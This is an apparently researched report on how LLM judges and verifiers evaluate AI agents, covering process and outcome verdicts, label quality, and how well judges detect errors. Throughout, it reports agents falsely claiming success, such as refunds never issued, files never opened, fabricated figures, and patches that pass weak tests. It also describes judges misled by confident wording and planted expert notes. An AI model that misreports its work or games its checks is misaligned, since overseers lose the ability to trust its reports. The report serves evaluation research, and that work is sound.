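Letting GPT-OSS reason for longer cut its mistaken flags by more than half. At high effort, its flags were right slightly less often than Qwen3's, but it made far more of them, and 250 were fully right compared with Qwen3's 148. Even these two better judges gave a poor reason for about a quarter of their flags. Human reviewers checked only flagged steps, so the study can't show how many errors all three judges missed.

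*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many faulty steps judges miss when agents operate desktop, web and phone applications. People labelled 5,634 steps as correct or incorrect, and about 500 were incorrect. The paper's judge, also called SeekJudge, uses one model to choose which screenshot to inspect and another to answer a question about it. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash in these roles, it found 43% of the faulty steps, and about half of the steps it flagged were faulty. A comparison system with GPT-5-mini found 31%.

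Those results are far worse than Mohammadi's, where the step judge identified the right step for every fault it detected except early stops. But the tasks are very different. The support desk has a written six-step procedure and text records of every result, while a desktop agent may take many more steps, most of them recorded as screenshots, with no agreed procedure to compare them with. Wan and colleagues also deliberately kept runs on which their system's judgments were uncertain, so its recall on ordinary runs is probably higher.

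### Process and outcome as separate verdicts

In the refund example, the outcome was right but the process was wrong. The opposite happens when a website blocks an agent that has done everything it reasonably could. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that a single verdict can't describe both cases. Their Universal Verifier, a judge for agents that use websites, gives separate verdicts on process and outcome.

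The outcome verdict is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score is the number of points the agent earned on a rubric divided by the number available, counting only the criteria that apply. In one task, a user asks what a window seat costs on a direct AirAsia flight between Singapore and Langkawi. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for establishing that direct flights exist, and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price, so its process score was 10 ÷ 13, or 0.77. If no direct flight had existed, the seat-price criterion would not have applied and the agent could still have earned full marks. For comparisons with yes-or-no labels, Rosset and colleagues count a process score of 0.8 or more as a success.

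An agent loses no points on the process score for obstacles outside its control, such as a login wall or a sold-out product, as long as it reports them. It does lose points for avoidable mistakes, such as choosing the wrong product or giving up after one attempt. An agent that reaches the right product, meets a login wall and reports it gets full marks for process but fails on outcome.

This notion of process doesn't fully cover the skipped eligibility check. The Universal Verifier writes its rubric from the user's request before it sees the run, and a customer who wants a refund will not mention the shop's internal rules. Unless the developer adds the procedure to the request, the rubric may omit the check. Rosset and colleagues measure how well the agent pursued the user's goal, while Mohammadi measures whether it followed the company's rules, so an agent can do well on one measure and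 badly on the other.

For each criterion, the verifier rates every screenshot for relevance and examines the most relevant ones. It scores the rubric once from the agent's text alone and again with the screenshots, and treats differences as possible fabrications. A separate pass looks for side effects nobody requested, such as an extra item in the shopping cart. In one run, the verifier caught an agent that reported a 6.2% improvement for an image-captioning model when the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. These checks take many model calls, 65 for a typical run with 47 screenshots.

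Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with the judges from two web benchmarks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, on 140 runs that their own experts had labelled. WebVoyager's judge, which uses GPT-4o, passed 45% of the runs that the experts considered failures, while the Universal Verifier, which uses GPT-5.2, passed 1%. When they switched WebVoyager's judge to GPT-5.2, it passed 10%, so most of the gap came from the newer model. The upgraded judge also became much stricter and rejected 44% of the successful runs, compared with 32% for the Universal Verifier, which suggests that the verifier's design helps too. The comparison may favour the verifier, however, because Rosset and colleagues had tuned it on these same 140 runs.

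The Universal Verifier then regraded runs on three benchmarks by two agents, the small Fara-7B and one built on GPT-5. Of the runs it failed on outcome, the last column gives the share that the benchmark's own verifier had passed.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success, own verifier | Success, UV process | Success, UV outcome | UV failures passed by own verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 49.0% | 37.9% | 60% |
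| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 79.4% | 71.0% | 72% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 25.8% | 15.8% | 23% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 64.9% | 48.6% | 49% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 39.6% | 23.2% | 25% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 63.5% | 39.9% | 49% |

The process rate is higher than the outcome rate in every row. Blocked websites explain part of the difference, but an agent can also score 0.8 on process with a wrong final answer. On all three benchmarks, the benchmark's own verifier passed a larger share of the stronger agent's failures than of the weaker agent's, possibly because a stronger agent's failures look more like successes.

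These figures depend on the Universal Verifier's judgments, which are sometimes wrong. In tests with human labels, it rejected about a third of the runs that people accepted, so some of the runs in the last column probably succeeded. The true success rates may well lie between the two verifiers' figures.

### When the human labels are in doubt

Studies of LLM judges usually compare their verdicts with human labels. For web agents, one of the main collections of human labels is *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025). Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four agents on five benchmarks, recording whether each run succeeded, caused side effects or went in circles. A second expert also labelled a subset of the runs, and the two experts agreed on whether a run succeeded 89.3% of the time.

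Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges, and none reached 70% precision, meaning that at least 30% of the runs each judge passed had failed according to experts. Some errors came from missing a detail of the request. A user asked an agent to buy a certain cereal, the agent stopped after adding it to the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. In other cases, the judge repeated the agent's mistake. One agent was supposed to open the item in the second row and second column but opened one in the first row and described it as the right one, and the judge accepted that description.

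The benchmarks' rule-based checks made the opposite error, recognising only 55.9% of the successful runs. One check required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 55.1% of WebArena tasks according to the experts, 64.1% according to a GPT-4o judge, and 30.8% according to the rule-based checks. The checks also ranked an agent running Qwen2.5-VL above one running GPT-4o, while the experts ranked the GPT-4o agent higher.

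Rosset and colleagues dispute some of the experts' labels. One of their own experts re-examined 30 runs that AgentRewardBench lists as successful and considered 8 of them failures. In one, the user wanted the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one pictured with a phone screenshot. If labels like this are wrong, judges were marked wrong for rejecting these runs and right for passing them. The re-examination was small, relied on one person and used Rosset and colleagues' own guidelines. It also covered only runs labelled as successes, so it couldn't find successful runs mislabelled as failures.

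Human annotators also change their judgments when shown what they overlooked. Rosset and colleagues had outside annotators label 106 runs, usually two people per run, first without the Universal Verifier's output and then after seeing its verdict and reasoning. The annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgments (16.6%), 31 of those from success to failure. One annotator had accepted a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the filters were right, but the verifier flagged a cheaper car still visible in the results.

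Cases like the Porsche suggest that many of the revised labels are more accurate. But the revised labels are no longer independent of the verifier, and Rosset and colleagues use them for their main comparison on these runs. Their main finding is that the verifier agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. Raw agreement on the original labels supports this, at 79% for the verifier and 80% for pairs of annotators. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.39 for the verifier, compared with 0.57 for pairs of annotators. The verifier also rejected 62% of the runs that people had accepted in the original labels, compared with 35% in the revised ones.

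Other studies have also found that careful people disagree with the reference labels. On the hard runs that Wan and colleagues collected, a human expert reached an F1 of 82.2 against the human labels, and a judge built on GPT-5.5 reached 77.9, only 4.3 points lower. In about 1,000 runs from another benchmark, they also found 71 on which a judge and the benchmark's rules gave opposite verdicts. People who rechecked those 71 runs without knowing the source of each verdict agreed with the judge more often than with the rules.

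Human labels are therefore best treated as the verdicts of another evaluator with its own error rate. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a judge that agrees with 90% of them could be right somewhat more or less than 90% of the time, depending on whether it makes the same mistakes as the people who labeled the data. Rechecking the disagreements blind, as Wan and colleagues did, can expose errors in both the judge's verdicts and the labels, but it will miss any error they share. Tests with planted faults avoid the problem of wrong labels, but they cover only the faults someone thought to plant.

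### How well do frontier judges do?

Mohammadi's judges were small models, and those in AgentRewardBench date from 2025 or earlier. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 newer and older models as judges on 1,019 runs by agents using websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows. Three annotators labelled each run, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The judges had no tools. They saw the agent's written reasoning and actions for every step, but only the last five screenshots.

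Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate judge at 89.7%, closely followed by GPT-5.5. Opus missed 11% of the failed runs and rejected 9% of the successful ones, so a strong judge from the first half of 2026 does far better than those in AgentRewardBench, although the runs are different. On a subset of 284 difficult runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed, its accuracy fell to 69.7%. About 70% of that subset failed, so a judge that rejected every run would be about as accurate. Opus did distinguish failures from successes, however, and judged about 70% of each correctly.

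Judges were best at catching planning and reasoning errors, which are visible in the agent's text, and worst at catching cases where the agent had misread the screen. Sun and colleagues removed parts of the judges' input to see what the verdicts depend on. Without the agent's text, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points on average and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which screenshots the judge saw moved accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Sun and colleagues conclude that judges rely more on the agent's account than on the screen, so they can be misled when an agent wrongly reports that it has finished.

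That conclusion needs some qualification. Removing the agent's reasoning but keeping its actions caused a drop of only 1.8 points, so judges get much of what they use in the text from the record of the agent's actions, which is legitimate evidence. The weak effect of screenshots may also reflect how judges use them. Wan and colleagues always gave a judge the decisive screenshot, and its verdicts got worse as they added more screenshots from the same run. Adding noise images of the same total size did no harm. The similar screenshots distracted the judge, which supports the approach of choosing screenshots for each criterion.

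Frontier judges are much weaker at grading how an agent reached its result. Annotators also rated the 440 successful runs on how efficient the agent was and how well its actions matched the request. GPT-5.5 did best overall. Its accuracy, averaged across the levels of each scale, was 68.2% for efficiency and 58.7% for matching the request, where Opus scored 52.9%. Always giving the same rating would score 33% for efficiency and 50% for matching the request. The judges gave almost every run the top rating, so an agent that reached the goal through poorly chosen actions usually got the same rating as one that acted as the user intended.

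## Do judges notice when an agent wrongly reports success?

An airline's agent tells a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 to the customer's card, but the airline's database has no record of the refund. This is a *false success*, in which an agent reports that a task is complete when the environment state shows that it is not. Someone would probably have stepped in if the agent had crashed or admitted that it was stuck, but in this case the customer thinks the matter is settled.

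*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives this example and measures how often agents wrongly report success and how well judges detect these false reports.

### How common is false success?

Advani used runs from two benchmarks in which a program checks the outcome. In τ²-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and the program compares the final environment state with the expected one, as in the earlier τ-bench. Eight model families, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. Advani searched the agents' closing messages for phrases that claim success, such as "has been processed", and phrases that admit failure or hand the customer over, such as "I cannot". Of the failed runs, 616 (36%) ended with a message containing only the first kind of phrase and 753 with only the second. The other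 361 messages contained both kinds or neither.

False successes made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently. That check may discourage false claims, but one domain isn't enough to show that it does. The share also varied by model, from 13% of GPT-5.2's failures to 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. False successes made up about 6% of all runs, including the successful ones.

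Advani checked 200 of these labels by hand and confirmed 91.5% of them. But a success phrase in a failed run doesn't prove that the particular claim was false. An agent that issued a refund for the wrong amount could get the same label as one that issued none.

In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents operate simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. Many write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so their claims can be counted without interpreting their wording. Of the 1,879 failed runs that had a status, the agent had written "success" in 1,425, or 75.8%. These agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The 75.8% also excludes runs that ended without a status. The two agent designs that Advani included had 1,042 such runs, and if all of them failed, false successes would make up about 49% of failures.

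Agents that design mechanical parts also make false claims. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had four models write code for parts such as flanges and brackets, then used a program to measure the results. Agents with a single attempt claimed completion 98% of the time. In 14.1% of attempts, the part looked valid and the agent called it done, but it failed at least one requirement, such as the position of the bolt holes. This rate fell to 3.2% when agents could revise their code and had to see the part's measurements before claiming completion.

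### How well do judges detect it?

Advani gave five judges about 95 false successes and 105 genuine successes from τ²-bench. Each judge stated whether the agent had completed the task and gave its confidence in that verdict. The scores below are AUROC values, which measure the probability that a judge rates a random false success as more likely to have failed than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

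| Judge | Whole run | No closing message | Checklist | No agent messages | Turn by turn | With task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.54 | – |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.51 | – |

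Most of the scores are close to what guessing would produce. With about 200 runs, differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance, so the table can't show which prompt is best. The scores in the last column are the most surprising, because none is above 0.63 even though a judge could have compared the tool calls with the specification's list of actions the agent should have taken.

These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and none could query the database. Claude Opus 4.8 missed only 11% of failed runs in Sun and colleagues' test of computer-use agents, so newer judges may well do better here too.

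Judges can also catch a false claim when they only need to check it against one criterion and one tool call. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent wrote in a welcome email that the employee handbook was attached, but its call to the mail tool included no attachment. The judge had a list of correctness criteria and marked the relevant one as unmet.

Advani's test on AppWorld can't support the conclusion that judges fail there too, even though the best AUROC was 0.54. It compared runs in which the agent wrongly reported success with runs in which it admitted failure, and asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task. The right answer was "no" for every run, so even a perfect judge would have had no reason to rank one group above the other.

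### Does the closing message mislead judges?

Advani's explanation is that judges treat a confident closing message as evidence of completion. In a false success, that message is the false report the judge should be checking. Three judges rated runs for failure on a scale from 0 to 1, and runs that ended with success language scored 0.27 to 0.36 lower than runs that ended with an admission of failure.

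This gap is weak evidence, because an agent's admission of failure is a good reason to think it failed. In a second experiment, Advani isolated the effect of wording by having GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident claims of success while leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of the 45 runs that had originally contained an explicit admission of failure, so the new wording changed only about a quarter of these verdicts.

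It also can't be the whole problem, because removing the closing message raised AUROC by at most 0.08, and no judge scored above 0.61 with all of the agent's messages removed. The judges were not good at telling from the tool record alone whether the task had succeeded. Mohammadi's step judge had a similar weakness at the simulated support desk, where it usually accepted invented promises even when given the full records.

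An agentic judge could look up the refund itself, but it may still defer to what it has been told. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four agentic judges a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. Depending on the judge and dataset, the note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct without it. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had migrated and then failed the run, in line with the note. The two Claude judges reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it in 67% and 75% of the correct verdicts that were overturned.

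A note from an expert carries more authority than an agent's account of its own work. When Brown and colleagues placed the note among the agent's messages, the effect was about half as large. On four of the five datasets, false notes claiming failure also did more damage than false notes claiming success. An agent's own claim of success would therefore probably mislead these judges less often than the headline figure suggests.

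Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to defer to any stated verdict reduced harmful changes from 18% to 5%. The instruction also reduced the share of the judge's wrong verdicts that correct notes fixed, from 30% to 12%.

### Can a simple text classifier do better?

Advani also trained classifiers that count words and word pairs in the agent's closing message and learn which ones are more common in false successes. On tasks outside the training data, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, well above the best judge. One classifier takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a judge.

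Another of Advani's comparisons exaggerates the classifier's advantage. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. But the reported precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's sample and 45% of the judge's. At a 45% rate, flagging 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes, so the judge found more than half of the most it could have found.

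The classifiers may also benefit from how Advani labelled the runs. Every false success contained a success phrase by definition, while a genuine success could end in any words, including a proper refusal. A classifier can therefore gain some accuracy by recognising the phrases that defined the label. Removing the 30 most influential terms barely changed the score, which counts against this objection, but related phrases remained. The AppWorld result doesn't resolve this, because the classifier's AUROC of 0.95 there is for separating false successes from admitted failures, which can be done by reading the status the agent wrote.

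Such a classifier seems to transfer better to new models than to new kinds of task. When Advani left one model family out of the training data, the average AUROC on that family was still about 0.9, though the training data included other models' runs on the same tasks. Training on airline tasks and testing on shop tasks, or the reverse, reduced it to between 0.66 and 0.70, not much better than the best judge. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back to 0.83. A company could keep its classifier when it switches models, but would need to label new examples when its agents take on different work. Even then, the classifier only recognises how false reports tend to sound and doesn't check whether the refund exists.

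### What do false reports by coding agents contain?

A coding agent's report can contain a dozen claims, and some may be false even if most of the work is sound. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had reported its own work inaccurately in 22.6% of those episodes.

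*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) classifies 339 claims from these reports. It includes a claim only if a user challenged it and the agent then corrected it or admitted it was wrong. A claim can appear in more than one row.

| What was wrong | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work reported as complete when part was missing | 110 | 32.4% | The agent reported "Done", but had pushed the changes to the wrong repository |
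| A condition reported as handled when it wasn't | 71 | 20.9% | The agent raised a search limit to 20,000 results, but the search page still requested 100 |
| An intermediate result taken as proof that something works | 56 | 16.5% | A plugin started in a test with a mock client, but hung in the real application |
| A misreported number, action or check result | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do files when there were 10 |
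| A wrong technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% | The agent said that a tool prints no completion message in trial runs, but it does |
| Evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version | 28 | 8.3% | The agent said a fix was in a pull request that had merged before the fix existed |

The claims in the first three rows, 235 in all (69.3%), overstate the success of the task. Many of them came with real evidence. For example, the agent that pushed to the wrong repository had also passed 225 tests. A judge that confirms the tests passed will find nothing wrong unless it also checks whether they cover what the agent claims.

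These shares cover only errors that a user noticed and the agent admitted, so they probably underrepresent subtle errors. To estimate how common false claims are in general, Yang and colleagues annotated 435 other reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.2%). An agent can complete a task and still report on it inaccurately, so this percentage doesn't measure how often the work itself failed.

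They then built FaithDetector, a judge that uses these categories to extract each checkable claim from a report and compare it with the record of the agent's work. As a baseline, they gave the same model, GPT-6 Astra, the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims, FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, with a false alarm rate of 2.2%. The baseline caught 60%, with a false alarm rate of 4.2%. In one report, the agent said that a list had "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught this and the baseline did not.

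The format may explain part of the gap. FaithDetector had to go through the claims one by one, while the other judge could stop after listing a few problems, and every false claim it didn't mention counted as a miss. The test also excluded claims that the records couldn't settle, so the 87% applies to errors that a careful reader could find in the records. The team that designed the detector also annotated the claims.

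### Giving the judge something to compare the claim with

Judging is easier when a program has already measured the fact in dispute. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, first tried a monitor that asked a model whether an agent's answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct. They replaced the question with a program that searches the tool outputs for the answer's main figures and recalculates totals where it can. The new monitor, which also gave agents advice during the run, cut fabricated answers from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs in which a tool was set to fail.

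It helped much less when a tool returned incomplete data without an error message. In those cases the rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, but the true total was $48,750. The sum matched the data the agent had received, so comparing the two could not reveal the error.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to claims about reading files. The researchers asked agents built on 12 different models to review collections of 100 to 519 files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. A program counted a file as opened if the output of the agent's tools included at least one line found only in that file.

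The judge, Claude Opus 4.8, received the agent's final reply and report and lists of the opened and unopened files, but not the trajectory. It only had to decide whether the agent claimed to have read an unopened file, admitted not reading it, or didn't mention it, without reconstructing what the agent had done from hundreds of tool calls.

Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of those runs the agent claimed a complete review, in 27.5% it didn't mention the unopened files, and in 19.6% it admitted that it hadn't opened them all. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof out of 240 and reported that it had read all 240 in full. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and complex after simpler ones failed to produce the behaviour reliably.

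The false claims also hid real problems. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but they had warned the user.

The judge graded each of the 774 runs eight more times and gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them. Most of the disagreements were over whether the agent had claimed a complete review or just failed to mention the gap, which can be a fine distinction. One agent wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it had never opened 85 of them. The repeated grading didn't test whether the verdicts were correct.

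The judge also can't catch false claims that the measurement doesn't expose. A file counts as opened if the agent has seen just one line of it, so an agent can skip most of a file and still pass. GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs. By the program's count it had opened every one, but only 57% of their lines had appeared in its tool outputs.

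## What do coding agents check before they call their own work done?

Yang and colleagues found that coding agents sometimes falsely report success even when their tests pass. A coding agent can run the code it writes, so it has a better chance of finding its own mistakes than an agent that writes a memo. Whether it finds them depends on which checks it runs and whether the mistakes would make those checks fail.

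### Printing values and asserting them

An agent can check a result by printing it or by asserting it. If it adds `print(total)` to the refund script, the total appears on the screen and the agent has to judge for itself whether the number is right. If it adds the *assertion* `assert total == 52300`, it has written a small executable verifier that stops the program with an error when the total is anything else.

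*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counted both in the test files that agents wrote while fixing bugs. The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, where the project's tests decide whether a fix works. All the models ran in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal setup that gives the model a command line and a one-sentence recommendation to test edge cases. The last two columns are averages over the runs that produced a test file, calculated from the paper's totals.

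| Model | Issues solved | Runs with a new test file | Prints per run | Assertions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 20.2 | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | – | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 20.0 | 3.1 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 34.2 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 17.4 | 3.5 |

The agents wrote about five print statements for every assertion. Unlike an assertion, a print statement doesn't fail when a value is wrong, so an agent can overlook the error and carry on. Printing is still a sensible way to explore unfamiliar code, and the counts don't show how carefully the agents read the output.

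Depending on the model, 51% to 60% of assertions required an exact value. Another 15% to 20% checked only that something exists or has the right type, and 17% to 23% checked a property, such as whether a dictionary contains a certain key. Few assertions accepted a range of values or expected a particular error. Exact-value checks are the strictest kind, but if the agent misread the issue, the expected value can be wrong in the same way as the code.

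Models that wrote test files more often did not solve more issues. GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file but solved nearly as many issues as Claude Opus 4.5. It may still have tested its work by running existing project tests or short commands typed directly into the terminal, which the count of test files leaves out.

To find out whether the test files affect the outcome, Chen and colleagues prompted two models to write at least one new test file and two others to write none. They then compared the results with the original runs on the same 500 issues.

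| Model | New instruction | Runs that changed as instructed | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 93.2% | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 36.8% | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 68.0% | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 74.6% | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 new issues and no longer solved 27 others, which gives an idea of how much results vary between runs. Kimi used 49% fewer input tokens without test files, so the files added little for the tokens they used.

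But the experiment can't show that test files are useless. The confidence interval for Kimi runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and a loss of six points would matter to most developers. Each model attempted each issue only once per prompt. The agents told not to write test files could also still check their work in other ways.

Some weaker models skip even a basic trial run. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) had six models each build the same small web service 15 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a demo of its finished program every time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash never did.

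Agents also add tests to real projects, where the tests remain after the task ends. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files that five coding agents proposed on GitHub. In 80.2% of them, the *oracle*, the part of a test that checks whether a result is right, was weak or not explicit. Such a test can run a lot of code and still pass when the result is wrong.

That percentage alone doesn't show that agents test worse than people. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared test functions in proposed changes made with and without an agent's help, and found that the agents' tests had 1.6 to 2.4 times the odds of containing an oracle, depending on the context. Both findings can be true, because many human-written tests may lack an oracle too. The studies also count different things, and a change to a test file may not need a new assertion. Neither result shows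 whether the assertions check the right thing.

### What does a passing test show?

A test can contain an assertion and pass without checking for the bug. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of an agent repairing a date-formatting function that mishandles locales, the regional settings that determine things like the language of month names. The agent edits the function, then writes a test that imports it and asserts that the output is a string. The test passes, but the buggy function also returned a string, so the test would have passed before the edit. A test that formatted a date for a French user and expected a French month name could have distinguished the two versions.

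To measure how often this happens, Xu and Wu run each of the agent's checks again on three versions of the code:

- the original buggy code
- the agent's patch, as it stood when the agent ran the check
- the fix that the project's developers made

They copy only the agent's test files into the buggy code and the version the developers fixed, so that the agent's own changes to the program aren't copied with them.

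Xu and Wu had GPT-5.6-sol work on 110 bug-fixing tasks and recorded 3,730 checks that it ran after its first edit. Of these, 2,548 passed for the agent, passed again when repeated, and gave a usable result on all three versions. They call these *positive comparable* checks and sort them by their results on the other two versions.

| Buggy code | Agent's patch | Developers' fix | What the pass shows | Checks |
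|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | Passes | The patch changes the faulty behaviour in a way the developers' fix also does | 1,007 |
| Fails | Passes | Fails | The patch differs from the buggy code, but the check depends on details of this patch | 370 |
| Passes | Passes | Passes | The patch hasn't broken what the check covers | 1,141 |
| Passes | Passes | Fails | The check contradicts the developers' fix | 30 |

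The buggy code passed 1,171 of the checks (46.0%), so passing them did not show that the bug was fixed. Some may still have been useful, since careful developers also rerun previously passing tests to make sure a repair hasn't broken anything else.

More worryingly, in 23.8% of runs without extra feedback, the agent submitted a patch after one or more checks had passed, but none of those checks could distinguish the buggy code from the fixed code. Some of these agents may have tested the bug in ways the method can't count, such as before their first edit or with a test that needs a function the patch created.

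Tests that detect the bug can still be too narrow. Of the 1,377 checks that failed on the buggy code and passed on the agent's patch, 26.9% also failed on the developers' fix. A team that used such a test to judge later patches might reject correct ones.

The quality of an agent's evidence helps predict whether its patch will pass the benchmark's tests. When Xu and Wu added it to a statistical model that makes this prediction, the AUROC rose from 0.52, close to guessing, to 0.69. This doesn't prove that better tests cause better patches, since an agent that understands a bug is likely to write both a good test and a good fix.

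### Telling agents that their test also passes on the buggy code

In everyday work, agents have no finished fix to compare with, but they always have the buggy code. Xu and Wu therefore tested whether agents do better when they learn how their checks perform on that code. They ran each task twice under each of three conditions. In the first, the agent received no extra messages. In the second, each new passing check triggered a reminder that a pass may cover only part of the reported issue. In the third, the software immediately ran each new passing check on the buggy code and told the agent the result.

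| | No message | Reminder | Result on buggy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended with only non-discriminating passes | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| Runs with at least one check that failed on the buggy code | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Issues solved | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

The result on the buggy code reduced the share of runs that ended with only non-discriminating passes by 7.8 percentage points more than the reminder did (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). Before the experiment, Xu and Wu had set 10 points as the smallest effect that would matter in practice, so the real benefit may be too small by their standard. The reminder's effect, about 3 points, could be due to chance.

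The feedback did not detectably increase the number of issues the agents solved. The estimated gain over the reminder was 0.5 points, with an interval from -3.7 to 4.7. A large gain was unlikely because the feedback led to a check that could detect the bug in only about 7 more runs per 100. Some of those patches were probably already correct, so a better test would only confirm that. An experiment of this size would probably not detect an effect as small as two or three more correct patches per 100 runs.

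Two smaller replications on 20 of the tasks gave weaker results. In one, the same model had to write a plan first and go through a verification phase before submitting. Only 8.3% of runs without messages ended with non-discriminating passes alone, compared with 18.9% for the same tasks in the original setup, so the feedback had little room to lower the rate further. In the other, Xu and Wu used a different model, GPT-5.6-terra. Its rate was much higher, at 40.5%, and the reminder lowered it by 7.5 points. Adding the result on the buggy code had no detectable further benefit, but that estimate ranges from 16 points better to 21 points worse, so a large effect in either direction remains possible. Both models come from OpenAI, so the results may not apply to other companies' agents.

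In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) also found no overall gain from telling GPT-5 to write and run a failing test before editing any code. GPT-5 solved 44.4% of issues without the instruction and 44.0% with it. An agent that misunderstands an issue can write a test that fails for the wrong reason, then write a patch that makes it pass.

Mehta also gave four models a bug report for code that had already been correctly fixed. Each model still edited the working code in 60% to 90% of its 50 runs. An agent that tried to reproduce the bug and accepted the result would have left the code alone.

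### A test that detects the bug can accept a wrong patch

A bad patch can still pass a test that fails on the buggy code and passes on the developers' fix. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a case in Django, a Python web framework. Programs often hold output in a buffer, and *flushing* sends it immediately. Django wraps a command's output in its own object, and calling flush on that object did nothing.

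The project's test writes "Working...", calls flush, and writes "OK". It then asserts that the underlying output was flushed at some point. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open-weight model, attempted the repair twice and produced the same patch each time. The patch left the flush function unchanged and made the write function flush after every write. The test passed because each of the two writes triggered a flush.

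Gao traced the flushes and found that none came from the explicit call. When Gao cleared the record after the first write and then called flush, the underlying output received nothing. Many users wouldn't notice, because every write now flushes. The patch also introduced a bug that crashed Django commands when their output objects supported writing but not flushing. These commands had worked before the patch.

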